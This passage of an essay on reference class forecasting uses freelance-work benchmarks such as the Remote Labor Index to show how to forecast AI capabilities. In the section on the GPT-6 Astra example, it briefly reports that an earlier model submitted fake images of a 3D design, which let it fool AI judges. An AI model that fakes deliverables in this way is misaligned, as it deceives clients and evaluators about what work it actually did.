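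The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later applied the idea to construction. Planners look up how far similar projects exceeded their budgets and raise the new budget accordingly. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method's first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, gives average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects and 96% for dams.

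A comparison task also defines a reference class. A forecaster who concludes that an AI can run a company because it is good at chess is using the class of systems that are good at chess, and should ask what share of them can run a company. Often nobody has checked, or the class contains only one system.

### Every case belongs to many classes

A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners. The two groups have different life expectancies, and we can't tell from statistics alone which group to use to estimate this person's chance of reaching 80. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of it affect other accounts of probability as well as those that define probability as a frequency.

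A single AI model can be grouped with models that are excellent at mathematics, models from the same company or models that can't see well. Each group may lead to a different forecast for the same target task, so a forecaster who wants a particular answer can usually find a group that gives it.

Kahneman and Tversky described choosing a comparison class as a trade-off. The cases in a broad class may be too different from the new one, but narrowing the class leaves fewer cases, and the new case may fall outside anything they cover. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which a more specific class gave more accurate forecasts but left fewer projects to base them on.

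*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A forecaster with one target task therefore has to argue for their choice of class.

### Does choosing a class deliberately help?

Most of the evidence comes from construction and world politics. In the 61 articles that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, reference classes usually improved cost forecasts, but not when the past projects were too different from the new one. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, using reference classes would have prevented some bad investments but also some worthwhile ones. Critics argue that overruns come from complexity and honest error more than from optimism. Even if they are right, correcting for past overruns could still work if the causes persist.

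Randomized experiments provide stronger evidence that training helps. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave some participants in a forecasting tournament less than an hour of training. Those participants were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. The training taught several principles, not only the use of reference classes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

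Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect the use of reference classes in forecasters' written explanations, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Forecasters who used reference classes more tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 in one set of tournaments and 0.32 in another. This could be partly because careful forecasters do many things well, including finding reference classes.

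Using several comparisons also seems to help. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts based on a structured list of similar past conflicts were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, although they may simply have known more. In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's *Robust analogizing and the outside view* found that a reference class worked better than a few familiar analogies.

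None of these studies tested how people choose comparison tasks for AI. They support parts of the following procedure only indirectly.

### A procedure

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Define success on the target task | Argument, and surveys in which wording changed the answers |
| Write down the linking assumption | Argument |
| Check whether earlier models that passed the comparison task also passed the target task | Indirect evidence from construction |
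| Prefer the target task's own trend, if it has one | Mixed evidence from forecasting contests |
| Use several comparisons, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty | Experiments support using several; the rest is argument |
| Record the forecast and score it | Indirect evidence from weather forecasting |

A definition of success should state who will judge the work, by what standard, with what budget and by what date. Without one, two forecasters may be predicting different things. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI.

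A forecaster who writes down the linking assumption can more easily ask how often systems that can't do the target task still pass the comparison task. Results from earlier models can provide a rough estimate of that rate. This check is less useful if only a few models have been tested on both tasks.

A forecaster who extrapolates the target task's own trend doesn't need to link it to another task, but has to assume that the past pace will continue, and trend extrapolation has a mixed record for AI. Often there is no trend to extrapolate. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to American jobs and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task covered by at least five test questions.

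If three comparisons suggest scores of 20%, 45% and 80%, the forecaster's range should cover at least 20% to 80%. Agreement among the comparisons wouldn't justify a narrow range, because all three may depend on the same mistaken assumption. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows the range of the combined forecast separately from how much individual forecasters disagree.

Forecasters can learn how confident to be by scoring their past forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better at predicting the next day's temperature, probably because they made the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learned the result. AI forecasters get feedback more slowly, and a few scores can mislead them. Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a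 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who forecasts 0% will score better than someone who forecasts 2% until the disaster happens, which will usually take decades.

### Will GPT-6 Astra complete half the projects?

Suppose it is early September 2026. OpenAI has just released GPT-6 Astra, and a forecaster wants to know whether it can complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The forecaster could make this question precise by asking whether Astra will succeed on at least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

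The forecaster should specify that people will judge the work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that AI judges overestimated an earlier model's score almost threefold. In one 3D project, that model had submitted fake images of its design, which a judge could detect only by opening the design file. The forecaster should also specify the budget, since one of the tested models could spend up to $150 per project and the others only $50.

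A forecaster might be tempted to use mathematics as the comparison task, because Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. That comparison is useful only if a model that can do mathematics most mathematicians can't do can also do work that thousands of freelancers do. Someone who believed this might give Astra a 90% chance of completing half the projects.

Earlier models' results give reason to doubt that success at mathematics predicts success at freelance work. In late 2025 the best FrontierMath score was about 40%, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) had found that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects.

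Time horizons would have been misleading too. The median freelance project takes a professional 11.5 hours, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. A forecaster who assumed freelance work was like software work would have expected Opus 4.6 to complete roughly half the projects, but it completed about 4%.

The index's own scores are a better basis for the forecast. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1in July 2026. The odds (successes per failure) rose from 0.026 to 0.192, or about 7.5-fold in eight months. At that pace, they would grow another 1.65-fold by September, for a score of about 24%. The biggest jump between record scores was from 4.17% to 16.1%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor again would raise the score only to 46%. A forecaster might therefore give Astra a 10% chance of completing half the projects, to allow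 for an even bigger jump.

Astra scored about 21%. The 90% forecast based on mathematics gets a Brier score of 0.81, and the 10% forecast based on the index gets 0.01. But one example chosen with hindsight can't show that forecasting from the index is better in general. The same method would have failed badly three months earlier.

### When the target task's own trend misleads

In mid-June 2026 the best score on the index was only 4.17%. According to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a research head at Scale AI, which helped create the index, expected no rapid improvement. Extrapolating the odds from the 2.5% and 4.17% scores would have predicted about 6% for the end of the year. But Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% within a month, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

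新智元 attributes part of the July jump to a new setup in which a second AI agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. A forecaster could not have predicted that change from past scores.

Traders on a prediction market had done better in February. On Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, they gave a 6% chance that the best score would still be below 10% at the end of 2026, and about a one-in-three chance that it would be at least 40%. They may have been thinking of other benchmarks, where scores had risen quickly from near zero. Those benchmarks are less similar to freelance work than the index is, but there are many of them, and the index had too few scores to show a trend. When a target task has only two or three scores, all near zero, the forecaster should also use a broader class of benchmarks.

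### Adapting instead of predicting

Narayanan drew a different lesson from the poor record of AI forecasts. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argued that people don't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technologies take a long time to affect society. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had plenty of time to plan compensation for drivers, but they didn't. He would rather people got better at adapting to technology they know is coming.

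This is good advice about many jobs, and forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting when employers will use it. But adoption can be fast when it requires no new infrastructure. If a client finds that a chatbot can write product descriptions, they can stop hiring freelancers for that work the same day.

虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on the freelance platform Upwork fell from nearly 15% of the total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. Their number then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The whole market shrank by 19.1%, so AI may not explain all of the decline, but Upwork acknowledged that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. Some demand has moved elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Still, someone who started learning to do small freelance jobs in 2024 had little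 time to adapt.

Other tasks need to be done only once. When OpenAI's system solved the Navier-Stokes problem, the result mattered to mathematicians immediately, even if none of them ever used the system. For tasks like this, people may not have a period of slow adoption in which to prepare.

Adapting also requires some prediction. Narayanan writes that there was little reason to doubt that driverless cars would eventually work, which was itself a forecast. Sempere concedes that forecasters may fail to imagine what happens, as most did with language models, but thinks that alternatives such as scenario planning could be worse. Some long-range forecasts also benefit from expertise. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts spanning up to 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists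 at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Reasoning from first principles

Erdil thinks AI progress can be predicted, but that extrapolating from what AI can already do is often the wrong method. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks AI can't do at all, he would ask what resources they require, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount is enough.

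In March 2025, as in his earlier essay on Moravec's paradox, he thought developers already had enough computing power and data for most tasks but lacked a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution produced one with fewer than 10<sup>45</sup> operations. Developers had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>, so they were at most 15 to 19 tenfold increases away from evolution's total.

Erdil assumed that each of those increases was equally likely to be the one that produced the algorithm. He expected three by 2030, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves roughly a 10% chance of human-level AI by then. He considered that too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

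Scores on the Remote Labor Index support his warning about extrapolation. Before the index existed, he wrote that models would do very badly on any good benchmark of remote work, and that a straight line through their scores might put success decades or centuries away. A line through the October 2025 and June 2026 scores would have taken about 36 more years to reach 100%, but five months later the best score was above 40%.

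Erdil's own estimate depends heavily on the 10<sup>45</sup> figure, which is an upper limit on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what developers need. If developers have used 10<sup>30</sup> operations so far, lowering the limit to 10<sup>36</sup> would raise the chance his method gives for 2030 from 20% to 50%, before any discount. The estimate also concerns human-level AI in general, so it can't show whether AI will learn to edit video before it learns to keep accounts.

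Erdil supports his case with a list of failed extrapolations, but failures chosen after the fact can make any method look bad. Reasoning about what a task requires has failed too, as when Hofstadter concluded that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. Erdil's version has the advantage of using measurable quantities, such as computing power and data.

A forecaster can use each method at a different stage. Before any model has had much success, looking at the available data and computing power, and at whether a verifier exists, may help the forecaster judge whether low scores are likely to last. After several models have partly succeeded, their results are usually better evidence. For freelance projects, that change came around July 2026, when three new models each beat every earlier score.
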